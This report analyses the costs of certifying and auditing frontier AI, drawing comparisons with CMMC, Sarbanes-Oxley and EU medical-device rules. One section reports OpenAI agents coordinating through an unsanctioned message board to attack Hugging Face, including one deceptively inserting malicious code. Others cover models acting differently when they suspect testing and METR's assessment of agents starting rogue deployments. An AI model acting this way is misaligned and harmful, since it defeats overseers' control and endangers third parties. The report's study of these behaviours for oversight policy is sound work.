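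METR published seven reviews, tests or assessments of Anthropic alone between March and November 2026. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed a review of the same section in the previous report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published this review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. A regulator that wanted such findings before the next release would need a larger team, which would add to the cost.

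### What the Hugging Face investigation reveals about computing

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after discovering that they could communicate through an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which had originally planned for two. They used AI models to review more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI gave them, and over 70,000 messages and files on the message board from the period they studied. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that this work used an estimated $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied.

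At the same invented rate of $10,000 per person a week, or $2,000 a day, three people for six days would cost $36,000. The computing cost about 11 times as much, although the researchers must also have spent time writing the report.

The investigators' $400,000 is not the price of an audit at any AAL, because they were investigating an incident. A certifier checks whether a company meets a list of requirements, usually before anything has gone wrong, whereas the investigators had seven specific questions about an attack that had already happened. They could not award a pass or a fail. Their scope excluded OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack, which a certifier would certainly want to examine, and the earlier incidents during training.

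It is still useful evidence about the cost of reading what AI agents do. The bill covered at least 1,000 transcripts, so each cost no more than $400. At that rate, an AAL-2 evaluator could read a sample of 100 transcripts for $40,000, or 4% of the cost of a $1 million audit.

Continuous review could involve far more transcripts, since the experiments that led to the attack involved tens of thousands of agents. Reading 10,000 transcripts a week at $400 each would cost $4 million a week, about what Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-3 to cost in a year. The $400 is probably much too high for routine work, because it includes reconstructing the message board and analysing the same records for several purposes. A smaller model could also screen most transcripts cheaply and pass on only the suspicious ones. But the AAL-3 estimate looks plausible only if the evaluator screens transcripts in some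 such way, or if the developer pays for the computing separately.

A fuller investigation would cost more. METR has acknowledged that one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedy fixed the cause. Forty working days at the same daily rate would use about $2.7 million of computing credits. The figure could be lower, since investigators would not have to reread everything each day, or higher, if they had to retrain models to find the cause.

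### How close is continuous review?

The broadest outside assessment of frontier developers so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before they answer, and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the companies' agents could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

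The assessment covered four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March, but the work took far longer. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which confidential facts it could reveal, and published the joint report in May. Cotra (2026), who had just run the project, described it in *Total research transparency would be nice* as a "multi-month multi-stakeholder process". METR tentatively planned to do something similar in late 2026.

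The best clue to the cost is a November 2025 request for donations, in which METR (2025) wrote that each of its three main lines of work, including risk assessment, could use about $5 million in 2026. Spread over four companies, that is $1.25 million each, close to the estimate for AAL-2. The match may well be a coincidence, because METR does other risk assessments besides the joint report, and the $5 million is the amount it requested rather than the amount it spent. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months for all its work, so it may be spending much more than it expected.

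The pilot was also more lenient than a compulsory audit could be. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR mostly avoided arguing with them about what they wanted removed. An evaluator that had to justify a certificate would need more time for those arguments and would probably need lawyers.

Deeper access does not always give the public more information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive confidential data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Unless a regulator receives the full version, some of the value of an expensive review can therefore be limited to the evaluator and the company.

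Evaluators are now asking for permanent access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo, which tests frontier models for signs of deception, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Leading developers promised something like this in September 2026. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the access Sam Altman had pledged.

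Five embedded evaluators working 50 weeks a year would cost $2.5 million at the invented rate, excluding computing costs. That fits the estimate of several million dollars for AAL-3. A developer could spend less by admitting fewer evaluators, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources.

The costs above are for continuous review. The other form of Tier 3, government approval before release, would add the developer's cost of preparing an application and the salaries of the officials who read it. The AAL estimates include neither.

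### Will automation make audits cheaper?

Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce the cost of audits over time, as evaluators reuse tests and equipment they have already paid for. But they think the saving could disappear, because evaluators may need to spend more on computing as the consequences of missing a problem become more serious.

The computing bill is the amount of material multiplied by the cost per page of having AI read it. If that cost halved in a year but agents produced three times as many pages, the bill would still rise by half. Those numbers are invented, but agents can produce a lot of material. In the Hugging Face case, analysing a few days of activity by agents that were supposed to be working alone cost $400,000.

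An evaluator also may not be able to trust the AI that does the reading. Stan reported that the investigators used a model from the same family as some of the attackers, and according to Perrigo they warned that their dependence on AI could weaken the investigation. In one case, the model's summary of an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private project did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. An evaluator can guard against this by running a second model from another company or having people recheck a sample, but either would reduce the saving.

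Tests also become more expensive as models get stronger. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. When a test becomes too easy, someone has to write a harder one, and the people who can do that are expensive. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, found that frontier models behaved slightly differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to. Older models sometimes revealed this in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do. An evaluator may then have to disguise its tests or study the model in ordinary use, which takes more work than running a standard set of questions.

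Automation will probably lower the price of an AAL-1 audit, since an evaluator can run much of the same test suite on each new version with little extra labour. It should also lower the price of auditing ordinary high-risk products, where most of the work is checking documents. The price of an AAL-3 audit will more likely rise as long as developers run more agents each year and those agents become harder to assess.

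### Direct costs by tier

The costs below are cumulative, so a company that needs a Tier 2 audit also has to do the Tier 1 work. A frontier developer that has already published a safety framework may spend little on that work. None of the entries is a price someone paid for a certificate. Only the computing entry for the Hugging Face investigation reflects resources someone actually used, and its cost is estimated at retail prices. The investigation wasn't done for certification, so it is included as an analogy.

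| Tier | What the money covers | Direct cost | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Self-declaration for a high-risk system in the EU | About €34,000 per system, plus €40,000–195,000 per company for management systems | Forecast (Renda and colleagues, 2021) |
| Tier 2 | Outside audits and file review for a 100-person EU company with one product | €68,100–105,150 at first, then up to €9,000 a year | Forecast (Renda and colleagues, 2021) |
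| Tier 2 | Outside audit of one management system, as for ISO/IEC 42001 | Roughly €33,000–49,000 | Analogy, from the same forecast |
| Tier 2 | AAL-1 audit of a frontier system | $300,000–600,000 per audit | Forecast (Brundage and colleagues) |
| Tier 2 | AAL-2 audit of a frontier developer | $1 million or more per audit | Forecast (Brundage and colleagues) |
| Tier 2 | A year of METR's risk assessment work, divided among four companies | About $1.25 million per company | Analogy, from a request for donations |
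| Tier 2 or 3 | Computing for a six-day incident investigation | About $400,000 | Analogy, from estimated use at retail prices |
| Tier 3 | AAL-3 or AAL-4 review of a frontier developer | Several million dollars a year | Forecast (Brundage and colleagues) |

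## How accurate were cost forecasts for certification in other industries?

Official forecasts of certification costs have tended to be too low, mostly because they include the assessment but omit much of what companies spend preparing for it. Some regimes have also had too few assessors. The best evidence comes from American defence contractors and companies listed on American stock markets. Europe's medical device rules provide less evidence about cost but a good deal about delay.

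### Cybersecurity for defence contractors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is probably the closest thing to a tiered AI regime that any government has tried. The US Defense Department developed it after its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently follow the security rules in their contracts. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes three levels. At Level 1, a company checks itself every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements and covers more sensitive information. Some Level 2 companies may check themselves, but others must hire a private assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to stop the most capable hackers, and government staff do the assessment. The self-assessments correspond to Tier 1 of the AI regime, the private assessments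 to Tier 2 and the government assessments to Tier 3.

The forecasts below come from the programme's final rule, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

| What the company pays for | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2 self-assessment, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
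| Level 2 private assessment, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 government assessment, over three years, on top of Level 2 | $12,802 | $44,445 |
| Meeting the extra Level 3 security requirements | $2.7 million, plus $490,000 a year | $21.1 million, plus $4.12 million a year |

The Department estimated higher Level 1 costs for small firms than for larger ones because it assumed that a small firm would hire outside IT help at $260 an hour, while a larger firm would use its own specialist at $97.

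The private assessor's fee is less than half of the forecast Level 2 cost. For a small firm, the Department budgeted $31,234 for 120 hours of assessors' time, out of a first-time cost of $101,752. A larger firm would pay its assessor $52,056 out of $112,345. Nearly all the rest pays people to gather evidence before the assessment and answer questions during it. The Department also assumed that every company would pass on its first attempt.

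These estimates already included the cost of preparation time, consultants and a senior manager's review, which the Department added after companies complained that the estimates for an earlier version of CMMC were too low.

The forecast's main omission is the cost of meeting the security requirements at Levels 1 and 2. The Department deliberately counted only the cost of proving that a company meets them. It reasoned that contractors had been obliged to take the Level 1 measures since 2016 and the Level 2 measures since the end of 2017, so they should already have paid for them. Washington Technology's *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026) defends the distinction, arguing that CMMC introduces verification but no new security requirements. That is legally correct, but the Department created CMMC because many contractors had not done what they promised. A company that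 had neglected its security would have to catch up before it could pass, and it would reasonably see that expense as a cost of certification.

Level 3 gives some idea of how much this can matter, because the Department did count the cost of its security requirements, which are new. A larger firm would spend about $33.5 million over three years to meet them, compared with about $162,000 for its Level 2 and Level 3 assessments combined. The Level 2 measures are more ordinary and must cost far less, but they could still cost more than the Level 2 assessment.

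Data on what companies have paid since assessments began are hard to find. The Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the federal government, had told the Department that its forecast was too low. In March 2026, the office was still asking companies what certification had cost them, according to NCMBC's *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Small Business Impacts Roundtable* (2026). In July, the federal Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimated that total compliance could cost a small firm about $593,800 with a private assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment.

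The first figure is nearly six times the Department's, but it is an upper estimate of all compliance costs, presumably including the security measures. Subtracting the Department's three-year forecasts from the SBA's totals leaves about $489,000 for the firm with a private assessment and $351,000 for the firm that assesses itself. These amounts should be similar, because both firms have to meet the same 110 requirements. The $138,000 gap may mean that the Department underestimated the cost of passing an outside assessment, or only that firms needing one have larger systems to protect.

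Assessors were scarce too. About 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov, and the SBA counted only about 100 approved assessors. If all of those contractors needed a private assessment every three years, each assessor would have to complete about 267 a year, more than one every working day. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported experts' view that it would take thousands of assessors to bring down fees and waiting times. The Department had planned to phase the requirement in, with about 2,600 private assessments in the second year, or 26 per assessor, which looks manageable. But GAO found that the Department had not documented what it would do if private capacity fell short.

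On 13 July 2026, four months before the next phase was due to start, the Department of War suspended the requirements for private and Level 3 assessments. It blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). Some contractors had already paid for private assessments, and new contracts can't require the certificates they received. Contractors must still meet the security standard and assess themselves, and the Department says it will carry out some assessments of its own. CMMC is therefore mostly back to Tier 1, roughly the arrangement that worked badly before 2019.

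The suspension may not be permanent. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the Department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked industry about reform, and that just over half supported the pause. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

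### Financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the management of every public company to assess the controls that keep its accounts accurate, which resembles Tier 1. At larger companies an outside auditor must also report on those controls, as in Tier 2.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, first estimated that section 404 would add five hours of work to each annual or quarterly filing. After companies protested, it raised the estimate to an average of 383 hours and $91,000 a year per company, not counting additional audit fees. According to a blog post in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the agency nearly lost its credibility over the $91,000 figure.

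Companies did not forecast their own costs well either. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, asked them twice in 2004 what they expected to spend on Sarbanes-Oxley compliance in the first year, then surveyed them again in March 2005, after the first audits. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* gives the averages.

| First-year cost per company | Expected, January 2004 | Expected, July 2004 | Reported, March 2005 |
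|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own staff | $613,250 | $1,283,385 | $1,337,935 |
| Consultants, software and other outside costs | $732,100 | $1,037,100 | $1,716,987 |
| Auditor's fee for reporting on the controls | $590,100 | $823,200 | $1,301,050 |
| **Total** | **$1,935,450** | **$3,143,685** | **$4,355,972** |

The final total was 2.25 times the January estimate, and each kind of cost had at least doubled. One likely reason is that the auditors' regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, adopted its standard for these audits only in 2004. In January, companies were still guessing what auditors would ask for. By July they could estimate their own staff costs much better, but they still underestimated the cost of outside help and the auditor's fee. The March survey covered 217 companies, according to CIO Insight's *Public Companies Find SarbOx Compliance Expensive*.

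The $4.36 million is 48 times the SEC's estimate of $91,000, or about 34 times without the auditor's fee, which the SEC left out. Neither ratio is a fair measure of the SEC's error, because its estimate was an average for all companies and the larger ones had to comply first. For the smallest companies, those worth less than $75 million, the estimate turned out to be about right. *Attempting to answer the 91000 question* (2008) reports that Lord & Benoit, a consultancy that helped small companies comply, put their average first-year cost at $78,474. But the amount small companies paid consultants before their first section 404 report ranged from $3,000 to more than $1.4 million, according to IAS Plus' *US GAO report on SOx impact on small public companies*.

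Costs later fell, though at first by less than expected. *Ask FERF Sarbanes Oxley compliance*, written after another survey in March 2006, reports that the decline was smaller than even the four biggest accounting firms had predicted. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reports that by 2013 the cost of the auditor's report had declined for companies of every size. But in 2007 the Oversight Board had cut procedures it considered unnecessary, so some of the saving came from asking auditors to do less rather than from experience.

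GAO also tracked audit fees at 98 companies between 2019 and 2023 as they grew too large for their exemption from the auditor's report. The median fee increase was $80,000 in the year before the change, as some companies paid for a trial run, $219,000 (13%) in the year of the change, and $47,000 in the year after. Fees levelled off but did not drop back. The sample is too small to represent all companies, and GAO had to use total audit fees because auditors rarely bill for section 404 separately. One study that GAO reviewed found a much larger increase in the early years, with fees rising by more than half when companies crossed the threshold between 2004 and 2007.

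Costs can also rise while the rules stay the same. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that audit fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the Oversight Board's changing demands. The Board's officials answered that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had inspected consistently. It is hard to know who is right, but inspectors can ask for more documents under the same standard, and nobody could forecast that from the rule's text.

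Smaller companies spent less in total but more relative to their size. GAO found in 2006 that their audit costs were disproportionately high. In a survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, cited in GAO's 2025 review, companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance, and those with more than $10 billion spent around $1.8 million. At those averages, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend at least 0.1% of it on internal compliance, while the largest companies would spend less than 0.02%. The SEC postponed the requirement for an auditor's report several times for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

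### Medical devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, demanded more clinical evidence from manufacturers and required notified bodies to apply for designation again. Many manufacturers with devices already on sale needed new certificates by May 2024. That timetable was a forecast of how quickly notified bodies could work, and it was badly wrong. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's 2023 proposal to change the deadline.

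Legislators had already postponed the start of the regulation by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. In March 2023 they extended the deadline for existing devices to the end of 2027 for the riskiest kinds and the end of 2028 for the others, provided manufacturers applied by May 2024. They wanted to prevent shortages of devices that hospitals depended on.

The regulation is weaker evidence on price. Notified bodies must publish their standard fees, but the bill depends largely on how many hours the assessors spend, so the published fees alone don't show what a certificate costs.

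### Applying the record to AI

Prices for frontier audits are mostly estimates of the evaluator's fee. In the first year of Sarbanes-Oxley, the auditor's fee was 30% of the total cost. In the CMMC forecast it was 31% for small firms and 46% for larger ones, and in a 2013 survey that GAO reanalysed it was almost half of section 404 costs. If the share for an AAL-1 audit were also between 30% and 50%, a developer paying a fee of $300,000 to $600,000 would spend another $300,000 to $1.4 million on top of it. Developers that already test their models carefully would probably be near the bottom of that range.

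Doubling every AI forecast would be a mistake, because Sarbanes-Oxley and CMMC may not be typical. They are well known partly because their costs were controversial, while accurate compliance estimates get little attention. Forecasts can also be too high, as Mueller's €31 billion for the AI Act was. Still, in January 2004 companies underestimated their own spending on Sarbanes-Oxley by more than a factor of two, even though the law had already passed. Anyone estimating the cost of an AI audit before a standard exists has less information than those companies had.

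Sarbanes-Oxley also gives some reason to doubt that evaluators' fees fall sharply after the first year. The drop that CEPS forecast for EU products is plausible if the notified body only has to confirm that little has changed. But the annual audits in Illinois are more like section 404 audits, for which fees rose and then mostly stayed high. A developer's own costs are more likely to fall, because it writes many of its procedures only once.

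The shortage of assessors is most likely to recur with ordinary high-risk AI in Europe, where there are many vendors. The AI Act's duties for high-risk products start in August 2028, a few months before the last deadline for existing medical devices. Where the same notified bodies assess both, AI products could join an already long queue.

Frontier AI has so few developers that certification would not need thousands of assessors, even with 15 audits a year, one for each company that the US Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule might have covered. But the work is much more specialised, and if only a few evaluators are qualified, losing one could delay several audits. Frontier models also change much faster than a defence contractor's network. A CMMC certificate lasts three years, and a developer with four major releases a year would release 12 models in that time. Each release could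 require new tests, so the developer would have less chance to spread the cost of preparation over several years.

Having so few companies does make costs easier to measure. The Pentagon had to estimate an average for tens of thousands of contractors, most of which it had never assessed. After the first compulsory audits in 2028, Illinois could ask each developer how many hours its staff spent on the audit and what it paid the evaluator.

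## What would certification cost beyond fees and staff time?

For a frontier developer, the largest cost of certification would probably be revenue lost to delay. A developer earning $50 billion a year could forgo roughly $0.8–1.2 billion if it had to hold back a new model for 60 to 90 days, while estimates for a fairly thorough (AAL-2) audit start at $1 million. Certification can also slow research, expose secrets and discourage updates. Most of the figures below are worked examples with invented inputs, and the assignment of costs to tiers is a judgement.

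| Indirect cost | Where it matters most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Tier 3, and Tier 2 if evaluators have a queue | The developer cannot sell until someone else finishes |
| Slower internal research | Tier 3 | Continuous review covers models before release |
| Exposure of secrets and model weights | Tier 3 and thorough Tier 2 audits | Evaluators see training records, plans and sometimes the model itself |
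| Repeated certification | Tiers 2 and 3 | A developer can reuse its own documents, but a second regulator may reject the first evaluator's verdict |
| Postponed updates | Tiers 2 and 3 | A change can require new tests |
| Products never launched | Tiers 1 and 2 | Small products may not earn enough to cover a fixed cost |

### Delayed release

**Cost of delay = extra income per day from the new model × days waited − income that merely arrives later**

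The developer keeps selling its old model during a delay, so the extra income is only what the new model would have earned beyond what the old one earns on the same days. Only delay caused by certification counts. Anthropic recently paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and some launches slipped, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). An evaluator's review done during that pause would have added no delay. Some income is also delayed rather than lost. An insurer that wants a model to rewrite its old claims software may pay for the job in March instead of January.

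Suppose the new model would raise the developer's $50 billion annual revenue by 10% from its first day on sale. That is $5 billion a year, or $13.7 million a day. A 60-day wait would defer $822 million, and a 90-day wait $1.23 billion. One day of waiting therefore defers more revenue than the several million dollars a year of AAL-3 review would cost. Doubling a $1 million audit fee would be worth it to finish one day earlier.

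These amounts are revenue, not profit. If serving customers used up half of the extra revenue, the lost profit would be $0.4–0.6 billion. If competitors have to wait too, these amounts are an upper bound, because the calculation counts every sale missed during the wait as lost for good. If customers merely postponed all their purchases, the developer would lose only the use of the money, worth about $14–30 million at 10% interest. The real cost could fall almost anywhere between those extremes. It could exceed the upper bound if only one developer had to wait, since customers who switched to a competitor might not come back.

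The United States came close to this kind of Tier 3 approval in June 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for vetting the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. Later that month, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers the administration had approved. Anthropic received permission for a limited release of Mythos 5 two weeks after the Commerce Department effectively banned it. A full 30-day wait would defer $411 million in the worked example. A limited release costs less because some customers are already paying. OpenAI still said such a process should not become the long-term default.

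Developers also had trouble planning for the wait. The White House completed its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Delay can outweigh fees for small companies too. If a firm selling emotion-recognition software expected €600,000 a year from a new product and waited six months for a notified body, it would defer €300,000 in sales. That is about three to four times the €68,000–105,000 given for outside assessment in the 2021 EU forecast.

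### Slower research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal wait of similar length but with a different cost. Developers could not use a much stronger model to help build later ones for its first 60 to 90 days. The wait itself would not stop a developer from selling the model, so the developer could keep the $13.7 million a day. The cost would come later, when its next model arrived late. If that model also added 10% to revenue and came 20 days late, the delay would defer $274 million in revenue.

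The 20 days are a guess, and the published estimates concern milestones for the whole field, not one company's products. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, the median estimate was that AI could fully automate AI research about two months later than without it. The automation of nearly all white-collar work would come 3.5 to 5 months later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The two results agree fairly well, but they are not independent.

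The delay can exceed 60 days because each new model has to wait in turn. Researchers limit the delay by carrying on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland considers the delay a benefit and wants a longer one. A delay that hurts a developer may therefore benefit society, depending on how dangerous faster progress would be.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. It exempts safety and security research, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interpreted the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with competitors. Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

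Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both could be right, because Anthropic's research continues during the postponement. The field may lose little time, but the product could still reach customers six weeks late, which would defer $575 million in the worked example.

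A fixed wait also delays more progress as research speeds up. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. At that pace, a 60-day wait would delay as much progress as a 120-day wait would have a year earlier.

### Postponed updates and abandoned products

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes. The obvious remedy is to test again, which gives developers a reason to make fewer changes. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models modeled on the approval of aircraft designs, would require a developer that altered its model during the review to repeat a large sample of the completed tests. A developer whose model had a fault could instead accept limits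 on where customers may use it, which might be quicker but would leave the fault in place.

If a developer moved from weekly updates to quarterly ones, the average improvement would wait six or seven weeks before testing began. Customers can wait that long for a better writing style, but not for a security fix. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests letting an auditor release one named version early to address a specific incident. A certification regime would need a similar exception for urgent repairs, or it could make systems less safe.

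Some products would never reach the market. The EU forecast puts the incremental cost of a Tier 1 declaration at about €24,000 per system, so a developer would drop an exam-marking tool for Basque schools if it would earn only €20,000 over its lifetime. Such losses are very hard to count, because the schools would never know what they had missed. A missing product is also not always a loss, since one that cannot pass a reasonable test may be better left unsold.

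### Trade secrets and model weights

Every evaluator with a copy of a model's weights, the parameters learned in training, gives thieves another target. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The expected cost is the added chance of a theft multiplied by the loss it would cause. If certification added a 0.1% chance each year of losing $5 billion (both numbers are invented), the expected cost would be $5 million a year, about as much as an AAL-3 review.

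The risk of leaking developers' secrets is a cost of certification only to the extent that it exceeds the risk they already face. *Certified Safe* notes that researchers have learned significant details about the design of commercial models through their public APIs. Developers also show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

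Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive documents, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Either method gives the evaluator less to check. *Certified Safe* instead proposes giving the regulator full access to the trained model so it could repeat any of the developer's tests. This would produce better evidence but make the regulator a more attractive target.

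Evaluators can also take ideas to a competitor without stealing any files. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period before people move between audit jobs and the industry, mainly to keep evaluators independent. The wait would also let some of what they know go out of date.

### Repeated certification

Governments also worry about secrecy. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It wanted to make sure the American systems were secure before partners received them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the American review was to come first.

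If a developer had to pass two 30-day reviews before release, doing them one after the other would take 60 days instead of 30. In the worked example, the extra month would defer another $411 million, far more than the $1 million fee for a second audit. Regulators could avoid most of the cost by running their reviews at the same time, even if each insisted on its own tests.

Within the United States, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois overlap. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing, and that a federal law should override the states. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees,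 because states may need to respond to new dangers. For now the overlap probably costs little, since only Illinois requires an outside audit and developers can reuse much of their paperwork. It would become expensive if several states demanded separate audits.

Under mutual recognition, each regulator accepts certificates from evaluators that the others have approved, and checks only what its own law adds. Suppose three states each require a $1 million audit, and 80% of the work is the same. Three separate audits would cost $3 million. With mutual recognition, the developer pays $1 million for the first and $200,000 for each of the others, or $1.4 million in total. The developer also waits less and shows its secrets to fewer people. A foreign regulator might accept a report without receiving the model.

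Developers might choose the most lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and a nonprofit body to supervise auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Such shared supervision would give one state better reason to trust an evaluator that another had approved.

### Review during development

Drug approval is a common model for Tier 3, and *Certified Safe* describes how its waiting periods grew. A poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration then had 60 days to reject the drug. After the thalidomide disaster, a 1962 law gave the agency 180 days and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. These disasters are a strong argument for testing, but their death tolls don't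 include patients harmed by waiting for a drug that worked.

Clinical trials for a new drug can take up to a decade in total, so producing the evidence can take longer than the agency's review. *Certified Safe* also reports that companies with many products are likely to get faster approvals, so the wait depends partly on the applicant's experience.

The same 60-day wait would use up much more of an AI model's commercial life than a drug's. It would take less than 2% of the ten years a drug might sell for, but about a third of the six months a model might have before a competitor overtakes it.

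Starting the review during training would shorten the wait. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the developer agree on the requirements and tests during training, and that the developer submit each result as soon as it is ready. A final review would still be necessary, because the regulator has to consider the risks together. In the worked example, completing 45 days of a 60-day review before training ended would leave 15 days and reduce the amount deferred from $822 million to $205 million.

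The proposal by annawang applies a similar idea to models that developers use internally. The developer would save versions of the model throughout training and send an auditor a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. For a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, the developer could use each version only for safety testing. Training would continue during this period. Stopping training for each test would encourage developers to submit fewer versions.

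Early tests can miss a dangerous ability that appears only near the end of training, so an evaluator would still have to test the final version. Early testing saves the most when the model has changed little since those tests.

### Possible gains

Certification might win customers. Brundage and colleagues predict that credible audits would make people more confident about investing in frontier AI and using it in high-stakes work. Amodei says that job candidates have told Anthropic's competitors they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and that the competitors then took more interest in that practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. This anecdote is evidence that a reputation for safety can be valuable, though it comes from an interested party and doesn't involve certificates.

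Investors may not mind a short delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait and the later pretraining date. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially as the shares had fallen below their initial offering price the week before. Certification would have to raise the developer's total revenue by 1.6% to 2.5% for a year to make up for the $0.8–1.2 billion in the worked example.

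Savings on insurance are more speculative. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and a discount is worth nothing on a risk the policy excludes. Even a 10% discount on a $20 million premium would save only $2 million, which could pay for an AAL-2 audit but is less than a day's delay would cost.

Access to public contracts is a more certain benefit, because a government can make certification a condition of bidding. But it can also drop the condition, as the Pentagon did with CMMC. A contract won this way is mostly business taken from uncertified companies, and the public gains only if the certified supplier is safer.

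Fewer accidents would be the most important gain. METR's tests at Anthropic and OpenAI show that evaluators can find faults that developers miss. It is harder to show that finding these faults prevents accidents. *Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024 despite more than ten million flights a year. But pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to that record, and the approval process did not stop Boeing from misleading regulators about the 737 MAX.

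A 60-day wait that costs $822 million is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a $100 billion accident by at least 0.8 percentage points. A developer might still oppose the wait, because the developer would lose the revenue while other people would suffer much of the damage from an accident.

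## Would small developers bear more than large ones?

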